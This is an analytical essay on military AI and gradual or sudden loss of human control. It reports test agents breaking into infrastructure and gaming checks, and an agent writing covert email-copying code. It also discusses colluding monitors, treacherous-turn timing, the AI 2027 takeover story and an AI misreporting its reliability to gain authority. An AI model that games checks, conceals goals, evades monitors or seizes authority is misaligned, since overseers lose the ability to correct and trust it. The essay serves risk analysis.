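OpenAI attributes the July attack to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. The set-up mattered, because the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold when the company repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products. But although the faulty test gave the agents a motive and an opportunity to attack, each could instead have reported that its task was impossible. OpenAI concluded that the attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

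Excessive zeal explains only part of the agents' behavior. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and a reader replied that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task. This explains the persistence, but many of the agents had given up on the task and were trying to get it marked as done, like an employee who falsifies results because the deadline is impossible.

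Getting a passing mark was therefore a goal of the agents' own, in the limited sense that it guided their behaviour though nobody at OpenAI intended it to. The goal grew out of the assignment, and different instructions could greatly weaken its effect. The investigators found little sign that the agents tried to deceive humans, as opposed to automated checks, or that they had a lasting aim such as gaining power. The agents could have been both overzealous about the assignment and pursuing an unintended goal, because training that rewards success however it is achieved can produce both.

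A later case fits none of these explanations well. On 17 October, an OpenAI research model in a training run was writing a document about health and fitness priorities. After its software replaced the conversation so far with an accurate summary, the agent began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. It then wrote code to send hidden copies of outgoing email to an outside address (Cornelißen, 2026, *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*), but never ran it. The agent had abandoned its task, so excessive zeal for the task doesn't explain its behaviour, and one episode is weak evidence of a lasting goal of reading other people's email. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text.

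### What would carry over to a military system

The effects of training would carry over most directly to military AI. Armies buy models from the same companies, so a planning agent could arrive with the same habit of seeking a passing mark. An army that trained it further in simulated battles would, like OpenAI, find it hard to make sure that every training problem can be solved in the intended way. Real missions can also be impossible. If no camera shows which truck holds the hostage, the agent should tell the commander that it doesn't know. An agent with the habits seen in July might instead give her an answer that looks well supported.

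A military agent could be safer or more dangerous than the July agents, depending on what it can access. An army could restrict a planning agent to a short list of actions on a closed network, whereas the July agents could write and run their own programs for days. But OpenAI had also meant its test network to be closed, and a military agent might have the authority to send drones. The agents in these tests ran without filters, and an army that wants an agent to attack enemy networks must remove them too, so the test agents resemble a military hacking agent more closely than they resemble a consumer chatbot. The rates from these tests still can't be applied to military agents, because the 29.2 percent figure comes from one model in one simulation.

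Better supervision would help. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out layers of protection, from containment during research to monitoring after release, and the company says that a second model reviewing risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the July runs it tested. A headquarters could use such a reviewer, but the July agents readily cooperated with unfamiliar agents running on the same model, and a reviewer built on that model might cooperate with them too. People would also have to act on its warnings. OpenAI's staff let the June run continue even though nothing worse than a delayed test was at stake, and officers in the middle of an operation would have stronger reasons to keep an agent running.

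In July, the agents accepted assignments from others whose identity they could not confirm. Nobody was trying to mislead them, but an enemy would. One agent noted that anybody could post under any name, and at least 19 adopted cryptographic signatures. Even so, one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. An enemy who got into such a channel could issue his own orders. He could also make a mission impossible by jamming a sensor or hiding a target, and agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to abandon their instructions.

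## Gradual and sudden routes to a loss of human control

The agents that broke into Hugging Face stopped when the company shut them out, but several published scenarios describe a loss of control that people could not undo. In some, armies hand decisions to software one at a time. In others, a system cooperates until it is strong enough to stop cooperating. Zweibelson allowed for both routes when he wrote that weapons could become ends gradually or suddenly, but these scenarios describe the steps in more detail.

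"Loss of control" needs a definition before anyone can say how likely it is. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things: the ability to set and change goals; a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and people and systems working toward goals that fit those of the people they serve. The commander in the valley would lack a working cycle if her radar picture arrived an hour late. Her planning agent's goals would not fit hers if it hunted radars for points.

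On this definition, people can lose control without a machine gaining it. If two automated air defence networks drew their countries into a war, the war might serve no goal of the people or the networks. Control also depends on the level, since a general can lose control of individual interceptions but keep control of the campaign. The definition is broad enough to include an army that fails to achieve its goals because it loses to a stronger enemy, so it also matters whether people can recover what they have lost.

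### Delegating one decision at a time

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) includes a short story called "Automated Warfare". Officers ask AI systems for plans, find them better than their own, and give the systems more influence. Then a new technology makes surprise attacks faster. Leaders fear that people would respond too slowly, so they let the systems retaliate on their own. They would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back. A system then mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates. The other side's systems do the same, and the war ends before anyone works out how it began.

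The gradual route can end in catastrophe even if every system stays at the first or second degree of self-direction, because it does not require any machine to have a goal of its own.

Parts of this scenario have already happened. Armies use software to propose targets, and Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, warned that "human in the loop" was coming to mean a person who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. For automatic retaliation, Hendrycks and colleagues point to MonsterMind, a system that, according to a 2014 leak, the U.S. National Security Agency was developing to block cyberattacks automatically. The leak suggested that a later version might strike back without human approval. This is evidence of interest in automatic retaliation, but not of its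 use.

Their precedent for the spiral is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs amplified an ordinary fall in the American stock market and about a trillion dollars of value vanished in minutes. The market soon recovered, helped by an automatic five-second pause in a major futures market. An exchange can pause everyone's trading because all the traders use it, but nobody can pause two countries' weapons in the same way.

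### Why two cautious states might both delegate

A simple game shows why leaders might take these steps despite knowing the danger. Suppose two rival states each choose between requiring human approval for attacks and delegating that decision to software. Higher numbers are better, and State A's result comes first.

| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
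| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps human approval, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping it. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping it. A gets one point more by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both delegate and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had kept human approval.

Now suppose a state's own systems might fail disastrously, perhaps by starting a war or ignoring a recall. If the state expects to lose more than one point this way, it does better to keep human approval. When a failure would mean losing 20 points, a state that puts the chance of failure at 4 percent expects to lose 0.8 points and delegates, while one that puts it at 6 percent expects to lose 1.2 and keeps human approval. Two governments that put the risk at 4 percent when it is really 6 percent will both delegate, and each can expect to score 0.8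 points instead of 3.

The outcome depends on a number that nobody knows, because no army has run such systems through a long war. Officials who want a program to continue have an incentive to believe a lower estimate.

Even a correct estimate may not prevent the bad outcome, because one system's failure can hurt both states. If each state loses 20 points when either system fails, and each system has a 4 percent chance of failing, A expects to lose 0.8 points from its own system and 0.8 from B's. A can't reduce the danger from B's system by holding back, so it still delegates, and both states end up with 0.4 points. Former U.S. Navy secretary Richard Danzig, quoted by Hendrycks and colleagues, made a related point about relying on military superiority: "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents."

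They also imagine leaders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman weapons if they automate, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they don't. If automating removed all risk of defeat, it would be the better choice for anyone who thought losing control was less than 9.9 times as bad as losing the war. That threshold depends heavily on the 99 percent figure. If the chance of defeat without automation were 20 percent, the threshold would fall to twice as bad.

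The game also assumes that delegating gives a state an advantage. It probably does in shooting down missiles, where people are too slow. The advantage is much less certain in command, where Hunter and Bowen expect machines to do badly. If the payoff for delegating alone were 2 instead of 4, each state would do better to keep human approval as long as the other kept it.

Repeating the game could also help. If each state could see when the other delegated and would respond by delegating too, a state that gained one point today would lose a point in every later round. But a software update can remove the need for human approval without changing how a missile looks, so a rival might not find out until a war.

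### Soldiers who can refuse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the idea of a gradual loss of control from armies to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments and economies serve people tolerably well partly because they need people's work. Voting and consumer choice also help, but they might lose their influence if machines did the work instead.

Human soldiers and police limit rulers in two ways. A government that mistreats its soldiers, or the part of the population they come from, risks a coup or having nobody to defend it. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building during an attempted coup, which soon collapsed. A force of obedient machines would remove both limits, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew. Rulers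 might therefore want to automate their forces even if they had no foreign rival.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with states that live off oil. These states need less tax from their citizens, so they have less reason to give them a say. The comparison suggests a tendency rather than an inevitable result, since Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and remained one. Automated armies would still need engineers and technicians, who could refuse to maintain the machines. But a ruler might find it easier to keep a few thousand specialists loyal than several hundred thousand soldiers.

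In the scenario so far, citizens lose control to human rulers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the rulers might lose control too. If officials relied on AI to tell them what was happening, what the law meant and what to do next, the state could come to pursue its own survival in ways that no human chose. No state has come close to this, and the argument for it is much weaker than the argument about soldiers.

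The table below grades the steps of the gradual route. A step is "observed" if someone has documented it, "plausible" if existing technology or a close precedent supports it, and "speculative" if it needs abilities or events that nobody has documented.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Armies use AI to sort intelligence and propose targets | Observed | Gaza and Ukraine |
| People approve proposals with little checking | Observed in experiments, disputed in war | Automation bias; conflicting accounts of Lavender |
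| Weapons choose targets with no link to a person | Observed, though details are uncertain | The Harpy; recent drones in Ukraine |
| Software retaliates without approval | Plausible | The reported plans for MonsterMind |
| A false alarm starts a war between automated forces | Plausible | The Flash Crash |
| Governments need fewer soldiers and answer less to citizens | Plausible | Some oil states |
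| Nobody, including rulers, can take the decisions back | Speculative | No precedent |

### Waiting until it is strong enough

The sudden route requires a system at the fourth degree, one that keeps pursuing an unintended goal despite attempts to correct it. Bostrom named the best-known version the treacherous turn. *Treacherous Turn* explains that a weak system gains more by cooperating, because people could otherwise shut it down or change its goals. Once it is strong enough to resist them and take what it wants, it no longer has that reason to cooperate.

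This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. A system that shares its makers' goals and one that is waiting for a chance to pursue its own would both do well in a test, and more intelligence might improve the results of either. Developers could conclude from a long record of improvement that greater intelligence makes a system safer, and that pattern could hold until the system turned against them.

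The timing of an attempt would depend on the risk of waiting. Suppose a system has a 50 percent chance of success now and would have a 90 percent chance in a year. If there is a 20 percent chance that people will discover or replace it first, waiting gives it a 72 percent chance overall, so it waits. If that risk is 50 percent, waiting gives it only a 45 percent chance, so it acts now. Replacing models often could therefore provoke an early attempt, which people would have a better chance of defeating.

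In the incidents of 2026, AI agents misbehaved while people could still stop them, and they left long written records of what they were doing. This is some evidence against the idea that an AI would wait to misbehave until people could no longer stop it. But when developers train agents not to misbehave, they may remove only the misbehaviour they can detect.

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger extend Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals to military power. They claim that any AI whose goals cover the whole Earth or have no time limit would need power over its rivals, including its owners, national governments, other teams building AI and other AI systems. It would therefore want weapons, or at least the ability to threaten. They think this applies even to an AI that wants to help people, because it might accept some deaths to protect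 a much larger good.

How much power an agent would seek depends on the size of its goal. An agent that wants only to pass one test has no use for an army once the test is over, and Thorstad would add that an agent with several goals may not pursue power without limit. But an ordinary retaliation system could start a war without having a goal of world domination. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore seem wrong to say that an AI without that goal would probably have little effect on global events.

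They are more persuasive about why an early revolt would be difficult. The AI would have to escape from its owners and improve itself at the same time. A small program that watches its surroundings would escape more easily, but self-improvement takes time, a larger program and attention to its own workings. An AI whose owners helped it would advance faster and have fewer enemies. Armed forces would probably be the owners most eager to help it gain power over others, and it could still turn on them after they had won together.

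### The military part of AI 2027

AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, tells a similar story month by month. In the darker of its two endings, a committee at a fictional company, OpenBrain, votes 6–4 to keep using a system called Agent-4 despite signs that it is hiding something. Agent-4 gives needlessly confusing explanations when people ask about its research, and it designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. The programs that monitor Agent-5 are either too weak to understand it or working with it.

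By late 2027 Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but people might still manage to "pull the plug", so it makes itself useful instead. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and promises better ones within months. The generals set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries open special zones where AI directs the construction of factories, and by the end of the year the factories are producing a million robots a month.

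In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace agreement under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs, though people think it will serve both countries. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

The scenario is fiction, and its creators say they explored many other branches. In the other ending, the company slows down and people stay in control. The darker ending is useful because it specifies what a takeover would require, which other accounts often leave vague.

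| What the system needs | Bostrom's treacherous turn | Turchin and Denkenberger | AI 2027 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting unintended goal | Yes | Not always, since a well-meant goal could also lead to war | Yes | Brief unintended goals observed; lasting ones speculative |
| Access to weapons | Enough power to resist its makers | Its owners supply them, or it seizes or builds them | Both armed forces supply them | Plausible |
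| Concealment | Until it is strong enough | If it plans to turn on its owners | From 2027 to 2030 | Observed in short episodes |
| Coordination among copies | Not necessarily | Useful, but copies can become rivals | 400,000 copies share a memory | Observed among about 1,200 agents |
| Fuel, repair and production without people | If it breaks with everyone | An independent energy source and a safe site | Robot factories | Speculative |

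A scenario that needs several steps to happen is less likely than any one of them. If five independent steps each had an 80 percent chance, all five would happen only 33 percent of the time. The steps in AI 2027 aren't independent, though, because a system clever enough to hide its goal for years would probably also be good at designing factories. Multiplying the odds of the steps would also give only the chance of that particular story, which is much lower than the chance of losing control in some way.

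### Closed networks

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the common objection that people can easily contain an AI and will test it thoroughly. An army can run a model on computers with no internet connection and keep its weapons on a separate network. This would make it much harder for the model to copy itself, gather information or coordinate with other copies.

In AI 2027, the government puts copies of Agent-5 on extra-secure computers because it wants them to handle secrets. Isolation would not remove a bad goal that the model already had. The copies could also act alike without exchanging messages, because they have the same training. Isolation also helps little if officers carry out whatever the model recommends. And it can fail, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's test agents found a way out of an environment that was meant to isolate them.

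Cyber weapons are a harder case because they are built to enter other networks. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* describes an argument by Dubber and Lazar (2025) that the most urgent military threat from AI comes from agents that plan and carry out whole cyber operations. Such agents could copy themselves, spread their work over many computers and back up their data. They would be a threat even without missiles or superintelligence. If an army lost control of one, the agent might keep running on other people's computers after the army shut down its own.

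### Fuel, repair and production

Machines depend on people for almost everything. If a drone fleet loses 2 percent of its aircraft a day and gets no replacements, half of it is gone in about five weeks. People also have to mine the metals, run the power stations and make the chips. According to the survey, engineers have little reason to design machines that maintain themselves, so they generally don't.

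A hostile AI would not need its own source of supplies while people kept supplying it. In AI 2027, workers build the robot factories for high wages, following Agent-5's instructions on smartphones and special glasses. Their help lasts as long as they trust the AI. If it breaks with people openly, it has to supply nearly everything itself at once.

The scenario's own numbers show how hard this would be. If the factories start 2029 at a million robots a month and their output doubles every year, they will have made about 32 million robots by mid-2030, or roughly one for every 250 people. If output doubles every six months, the total will be about 60 million. Those robots would have to take over the mines, power grids and chip factories almost immediately. This is not impossible, since they could work day and night and would not need to grow food for billions of people, but it is the step with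 the least evidence behind it.

An AI could also avoid this problem by threatening people instead of killing them. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that it might blackmail people with the threat of a global catastrophe. Frightened people would then keep the power stations running. The AI would need to control terrible weapons, but it wouldn't need a robot economy.

### Rival systems and cautious successors

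Another objection is that if several companies and countries had AI systems of similar strength, the others could expose or resist one that turned on people. Turchin and Denkenberger list this balance among their peaceful alternatives. They calculate that if a thousand teams succeeded at random times over a year, the second would succeed about eight hours after the first, though they admit that most of the thousand or so existing teams were not trying to build general AI. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* revises AI 2027 to give OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind.

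Rival AI systems protect people only if they don't make a deal with each other. In AI 2027, the Chinese system understands what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other against humanity. The July agents also cooperated readily, though they ran on closely related models. Competing systems from different makers might be less likely to cooperate, but people could die if they fought. Turchin and Denkenberger think two AIs with similar power might settle into something like the Cold War, with the same risk of unintended war.

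Rivalry could also arise between an AI and its own successor. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the result, just as people have reason to fear a more capable AI, because the new system might have different goals and push the old one aside. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 solves this problem by making Agent-5 serve it. This assumes that Agent-4 can control a more capable successor, which human researchers have not yet learned to do.

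Some sceptics also doubt that the rapid self-improvement in these scenarios is near. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) distinguishes improving parts of an AI under human direction from a process that sustains itself. It draws a comparison with biology, where seventy years of progress on components have not yet produced self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals. This is a useful warning against assuming that good components add up to a self-sustaining whole. But AI developers already have working systems that write software and help with research, while biologists still have to assemble their first. Slow self-improvement would also delay only the sudden route, and would not change the risk of losing control when two armies delegate retaliation to ordinary software.

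### Institutions that can reverse course

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out people who fight back. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. Historically, people have protested, formed movements and changed the rules when a technology threatened them. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new military technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

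Some evidence supports this view. American leaders kept the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves even as SAGE automated other parts of air defence, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results. The survey also cites a poll of AI researchers in which a slight majority considered the American military the institution most likely to produce harmful AI. Those who disagreed pointed to the military's experience with security and its reluctance to develop weapons that might backfire, such as biological ones.

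Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but argue that pressure in one area spreads to others. For example, a government might try to restrain companies while they use their wealth to influence it. War adds another difficulty, because leaders might regret delegating and still refuse to be the first to reverse it. In the delegation game, once both states have delegated, if only one restores human approval, its score drops from 2 points to 1.

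Resistance could also be violent. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval that people cause because they expect a superhuman AI, whether or not one arrives. Turchin and Denkenberger give the military example of a state that is falling behind and attacks its rival's AI laboratories and chip factories before it is too late. People would be making the decisions, and they could start the war they had hoped to prevent.

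### How gradual delegation could supply the access for a sudden break

The gradual and sudden routes could combine. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat AI systems with the wrong goals and the slow loss of human influence as separate causes of risk, but expect most real cases to involve several causes. A system with a lasting unintended goal could do little if it only summarised reports. After ten years of delegation, the same system might schedule maintenance, choose targets and control interceptors. Officers would have handed over these tasks for good reasons, so the system would not have to seize them.

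Turchin and Denkenberger found an early version of this idea in a 1959 novel by Stanisław Lem. A character in it expects each superpower to build an electronic brain to plan its strategy. The brain would need more and more data and money, and parliament would lose its say because stopping to debate a request would give the other side the lead. People would become pawns in a game between two machines.

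A system that has been given some authority can also influence whether it gets more. In the game, each state kept human approval if it expected to lose more than one point from its own software. If the government asks that software how reliable it is and how far ahead the enemy is, a system that wanted more authority could report an expected loss of 0.8 instead of 1.2 to get that approval removed. Agent-5 does something similar when it exaggerates the Chinese threat. An honest system that underestimated its own faults would have the same effect.

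Removing soldiers would also make a sudden break easier. A human crew ordered to fire on its own capital could refuse, whether the order came from a dictator or a planning agent. Replacing the crew with software would remove that check.

People can still limit what a system could do if it turned against them. They decide which networks it can reach, whether launching a missile requires a code that only an officer has, and whether estimates of the system's reliability come from an independent source. If a planning agent turned against an army that had kept these safeguards, it could produce misleading plans and perhaps persuade some officers to follow them, but it could not launch the missiles by itself.

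## What war would become if its weapons had ends of their own

If an army lost control of its weapons during a war, the fighting could continue after every government involved wanted it to stop. That possibility conflicts with the best-known account of war. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon, argued in *On War* (1832) that war continues policy by other means. A government that wants a province, for example, uses force because it could not get the province by talking.

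Clausewitz also wrote that three forces shape every war: passion, above all the hatred between the two sides; chance, which commanders deal with through skill and courage; and reason, which makes war serve a political purpose. Holmes, a scholar at Swansea University, sees the three as competing and thinks policy prevails only occasionally. On his reading, war has usually been a poor instrument of policy, even with people doing all the fighting.

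The radar-hunting agent in the valley feels no hatred, and its goal is not its government's. Chance still affects it, since a decoy may crash or fail to fool the enemy crew. If such agents did most of the fighting, passion and policy would still drive the people who sent them, but might have little influence on what happened next.

### Would the nature of war change?

Military writers distinguish the nature of war, which is what makes it war, from its character, which is how people fight at a given time. War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, gives the usual view that war is always violent, interactive and political, but its character changes with technology, law and ethics. Air University's *Techno-Fetishism and Meta-Rhetoric* explains that the nature of war should be permanent because human nature is constant and each of Clausewitz's three forces has a human element.

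That explanation works only while people make the decisions. Yet *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) observes that much of the debate about military AI treats the nature of war as fixed. *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (Compagnoni, 2023) calls this permanence "an article of faith that is constantly put to trial".

Payne (2018) argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI could change war more deeply than the atomic bomb had, because it could take over some of the thinking that leaders do. Nuclear weapons changed what leaders could threaten, but humans still made the threats. Cold War leaders bluffed, misread one another and worried about their credibility, as leaders always had. Payne therefore disagrees with the strategist Bernard Brodie, who reportedly said on hearing of the bomb that everything he had written was obsolete.

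One of Payne's examples is prestige. People often discover how much they want something only after fighting starts. A government that would have traded away an island in January may refuse to in March, because the enemy has humiliated it there. A machine without pride would have to notice that its government's wishes had changed. It would also have to decide whether to serve what the government wanted at the outset, what it wants now, or what it will probably want later, and each choice could lead to different targets.

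This argument doesn't require a weapon with unintended goals. In 2018 Payne saw no imminent prospect of a malign machine like those in films. He thought the danger was that machines would solve problems differently from people. According to a 2019 NDU Press review of his book on the same theme, he admitted the argument was speculative. Language models have since made part of it less convincing. Payne expected strategy to come from an intelligence without a body or a culture, but these models learned from human writing, and in his later games they bluffed and wrote about their reputations much as Cold War strategists did.

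Hoffman, a retired Marine officer at the National Defense University, takes a middle position in *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* He thinks AI will change the nature of war by degrees. Leaders may delegate more because attacks come faster, and the public may care less about a war that robots fight. He warns that political control may weaken if robots that teach themselves act independently. But he expects war to remain an instrument of policy as long as people direct it, write the code and maintain the machines.

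The last two of those conditions are not enough, since OpenAI's staff met both and their agents still broke into Hugging Face. Hoffman's claim therefore depends on whether people can really direct the machines. Zweibelson expects that people eventually won't be able to, so he thinks the nature of war could change completely.

One could also keep Clausewitz's definition and conclude that violence without a political purpose is not war. Old landmines kill people decades after a peace treaty, and nobody says the war is still going on. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine similarly calls war an expression of humanity that people cannot delegate. But a country under attack from a neighbour's drones won't wait to find out whether anyone chose the attack. If it strikes back to make the neighbour stop, its own violence has a political purpose, and the two countries are at war whatever started it.

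### Whose war would it be?

Suppose State A and State B are fighting over a province. A's weapons might pursue A's aim by means that A would reject, such as shutting down a hospital's power supply to disable a radar. The war would still serve A's policy, and A could end it by ordering the weapons to stop. But B would probably assume that A had chosen to attack the hospital. If B then bombed one of A's hospitals, A's aims might change, and a limited war could become a much larger one.

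If A's weapons kept hunting radars after A had ordered a ceasefire, they would instead be acting as a third party. A and B would then share an interest in stopping them. A could tell B where the weapons were, how they chose targets and how to jam them. But these are among the secrets a government least wants to share in wartime, and B might suspect a trick.

The machines on both sides might also respond to each other, either by escalating or by ceasing to fight. If two opposing air defence agents both earned points for surviving, each might learn to leave the other alone as long as the other did the same. British and German troops did this in quiet parts of the front in the First World War, shelling each other at predictable hours or aiming to miss. Their commanders disrupted these arrangements by ordering raids, and could check that the troops had carried them out by asking for prisoners.

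Most people would welcome less killing if opposing weapons made a truce on their own. But a government could lose a province it believed its machines were defending, and the truce could end without any government knowing why.

### Why a government might be unable to make peace

War harms both sides, so they would be better off agreeing at the start to whatever terms the fighting would produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks what stops rational governments from doing so. Its model treats war as a lottery that harms both sides whoever wins, and it shows how unreliable weapons could hinder peace.

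Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 10 by fighting, whether it wins or not. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 10, or 40, to each side. Both sides prefer any division that gives each more than 40 to war, so they can agree on anything between 40–60 and 60–40. The figures here and below are illustrative.

Now suppose A's weapons ignore the ceasefire with probability *q*, and B loses 40 if they do. An even split is worth 50 − 40*q* to B. If *q* is above 0.25, this is less than 40, so B would rather fight. A could offer B a larger share, but A won't give away more than 60 because it can get 40 by fighting. A share of 60 is worth 60 − 40*q* to B, which is less than 40 if *q* is above 0.5, so no division then satisfies both sides.

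| Chance that A's weapons ignore the ceasefire | Value of an even split to B | Smallest share B accepts | What that leaves A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 44 | 56 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 34 | 56 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 26 | 64 | 36, so A prefers to fight |

If B's weapons are as unreliable as A's and do as much damage, peace becomes impossible at a lower value of *q*. Each side then needs a share of 40 + 40*q*, and the two shares add up to more than 100 once *q* passes 0.25.

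The problem gets worse when each side loses less by fighting. Hoffman expects robots to make war less politically damaging because fewer soldiers die. If each side lost only 2 instead of 10, fighting would be worth 48 to each, and the possible agreements would run only from 48–52 to 52–48. B would refuse an even split if *q*, the chance that the weapons won't stop, were above 0.05, and no division would work if it were above 0.1.

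The model assumes that the weapons are harmless once the war is over, perhaps because B destroys them in the fighting. If they were just as likely to go on attacking B after a war as after a ceasefire, both options would become worse for B by the same amount, and B would have no extra reason to fight. The strength of that reason depends on how much a war would reduce the danger. If a war only halved the chance of later attacks, B would accept an even split until *q* reached 0.5.

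Governments could also reduce the damage. If A's information about its own weapons let B shoot down half of them, B's loss would fall from 40 to 20, and B would again accept an even split up to a *q* of 0.5. A could also promise to pay for any damage, which would show that it trusted its own weapons, though B would have to believe the promise.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments fail to reach an agreement. One is that each has private information and a reason to lie about it. A knows more than B about how reliable its weapons are and would like B to believe that *q* is low, though A might not know the true figure either. A could also order an attack after the ceasefire and blame the software, so B would find it hard to believe A even if the software really were at fault.

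The other reason is that a government may be unable to commit to a deal. In Fearon's account, commitments fail because a state would later gain by breaking them. A state whose weapons had their own ends could fail to keep an agreement even if it gained nothing by breaking it. His model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, which would be a poor description of a state with such weapons.

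More ordinary forms of military AI could also make bargaining fail in the same model. If each side thinks it has better software and a greater than 60 percent chance of winning, each expects more than 50 from fighting, and no division can satisfy both. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power can also make bargaining break down. A state that expected its rival's next software update to be decisive might attack before the update arrived.

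### Surrender and deterrence

Soldiers surrender because they expect the enemy to stop shooting. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloths at a small American drone that was directing a battleship's guns. The surrender worked because people were watching the drone's video. A weapon without an operator would itself have to recognise the gesture and have some reason to respect it. The radar-hunting agent might recognise a white flag and attack anyway, because it would still earn points for destroying the radar after the crew surrendered.

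If surrendering did not stop the attacks, defeated soldiers and governments would have little reason to stop fighting. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre said he thinks people will still have to suffer before one side gives in, even in wars between machines. A government that had lost only robots could keep building more. According to Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, Scharre compares hopes for bloodless robot wars to those of the inventor of the Gatling gun, who thought a faster gun would save lives because armies would need fewer soldiers.

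Deterrence also requires an adversary to believe that it won't be struck if it holds back. Suppose B would gain 20 by attacking A and lose 50 if A struck it. If A retaliates nine times out of ten, an attack is worth 20 − 45, or minus 25, so B is better off doing nothing. But if there is more than a 50 percent chance that A's weapons will strike B anyway, doing nothing is worth less than minus 25, and B does better to attack.

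Nuclear planners call a version of this the always/never dilemma. They want weapons that always fire when the leader gives a valid order and never fire without one, but safeguards against an accidental launch can also block an authorised one. Scharre accepts that AI might help with both by making warnings more reliable and giving leaders more time. A weapon with its own ends could fail in both ways, by ignoring an order to fire or an order to hold back.

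It might also be hard to deter such a weapon directly. People fear losing what they have, and Payne thinks this tends to favour defenders, who value what they hold more than attackers value what they might gain. A machine need not share that fear. Threatening A's capital would not affect an agent whose only goal was to destroy radars. B would have to find out what the agent's goal was, then threaten something the goal depended on, such as its supply of drones.

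### A war that starts in seconds

Scharre uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated systems escalate before people can intervene. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he compares it to stock-market crashes like the one in 2010, in which trading programs reacted to price changes that other programs had just caused.

Weapons could interact in a similar way. Suppose two automated defence systems face each other across a border, and each answers any hostile move with 10 percent more force than it met. By the 25th response, the force is more than ten times what it was at the start. This takes 25 seconds if each response takes a second, but about a day if officers spend an hour on each one, which leaves time for one government to call the other.

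Speed alone would not cause escalation, however. If each system answered with 10 percent *less* force than it received, the exchange would shrink to under a tenth of its original size by the 25th response, and faster systems would end it sooner. A flash war therefore requires systems that both react quickly and overreact, but they need not have unintended goals.

The comparison with markets has limits. Trading programs exchange orders in fractions of a second, but a drone has to fly to its target and an army eventually runs out of missiles, so fighting on land or at sea would probably escalate more slowly. Cyberattacks are more like trading. In other ways, war is more dangerous than trading. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Trading firms also test their programs against real markets every day, whereas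 an army may not encounter its enemy's software until a war.

After the 2010 crash, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too quickly. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests applying their lessons to military AI, and Defense One calls a person in the loop a "human circuit breaker". Scharre sees no good way to call a timeout in a war, but a state could still limit its own systems. For example, it could let them shoot down missiles above its territory but require an officer's approval before they fire across the border. That limit would break the chain of responses even if the other side did not adopt it, though the state might lose weapons it could have saved by firing first.

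Such limits are easier to write for missiles than for a crisis as a whole. Scharre says a government can tell an officer, "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war." The officer may not know exactly what this means, but he can use his judgement. Scharre doubts that AI would understand the consequences in the same way. Rodriguez replies that language models seem able to take the stakes into account and can learn caution in training. The models can discuss the stakes well, but Payne's later experiment suggests that this does not guarantee restraint.

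The gravest version of this danger is that people might still choose to start a war but lose the ability to control its escalation or end it when they wanted. Scharre makes this argument in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from one of his books. He thinks this is unlikely in the near or medium term and expects any such change to take decades.

### Who would be responsible?

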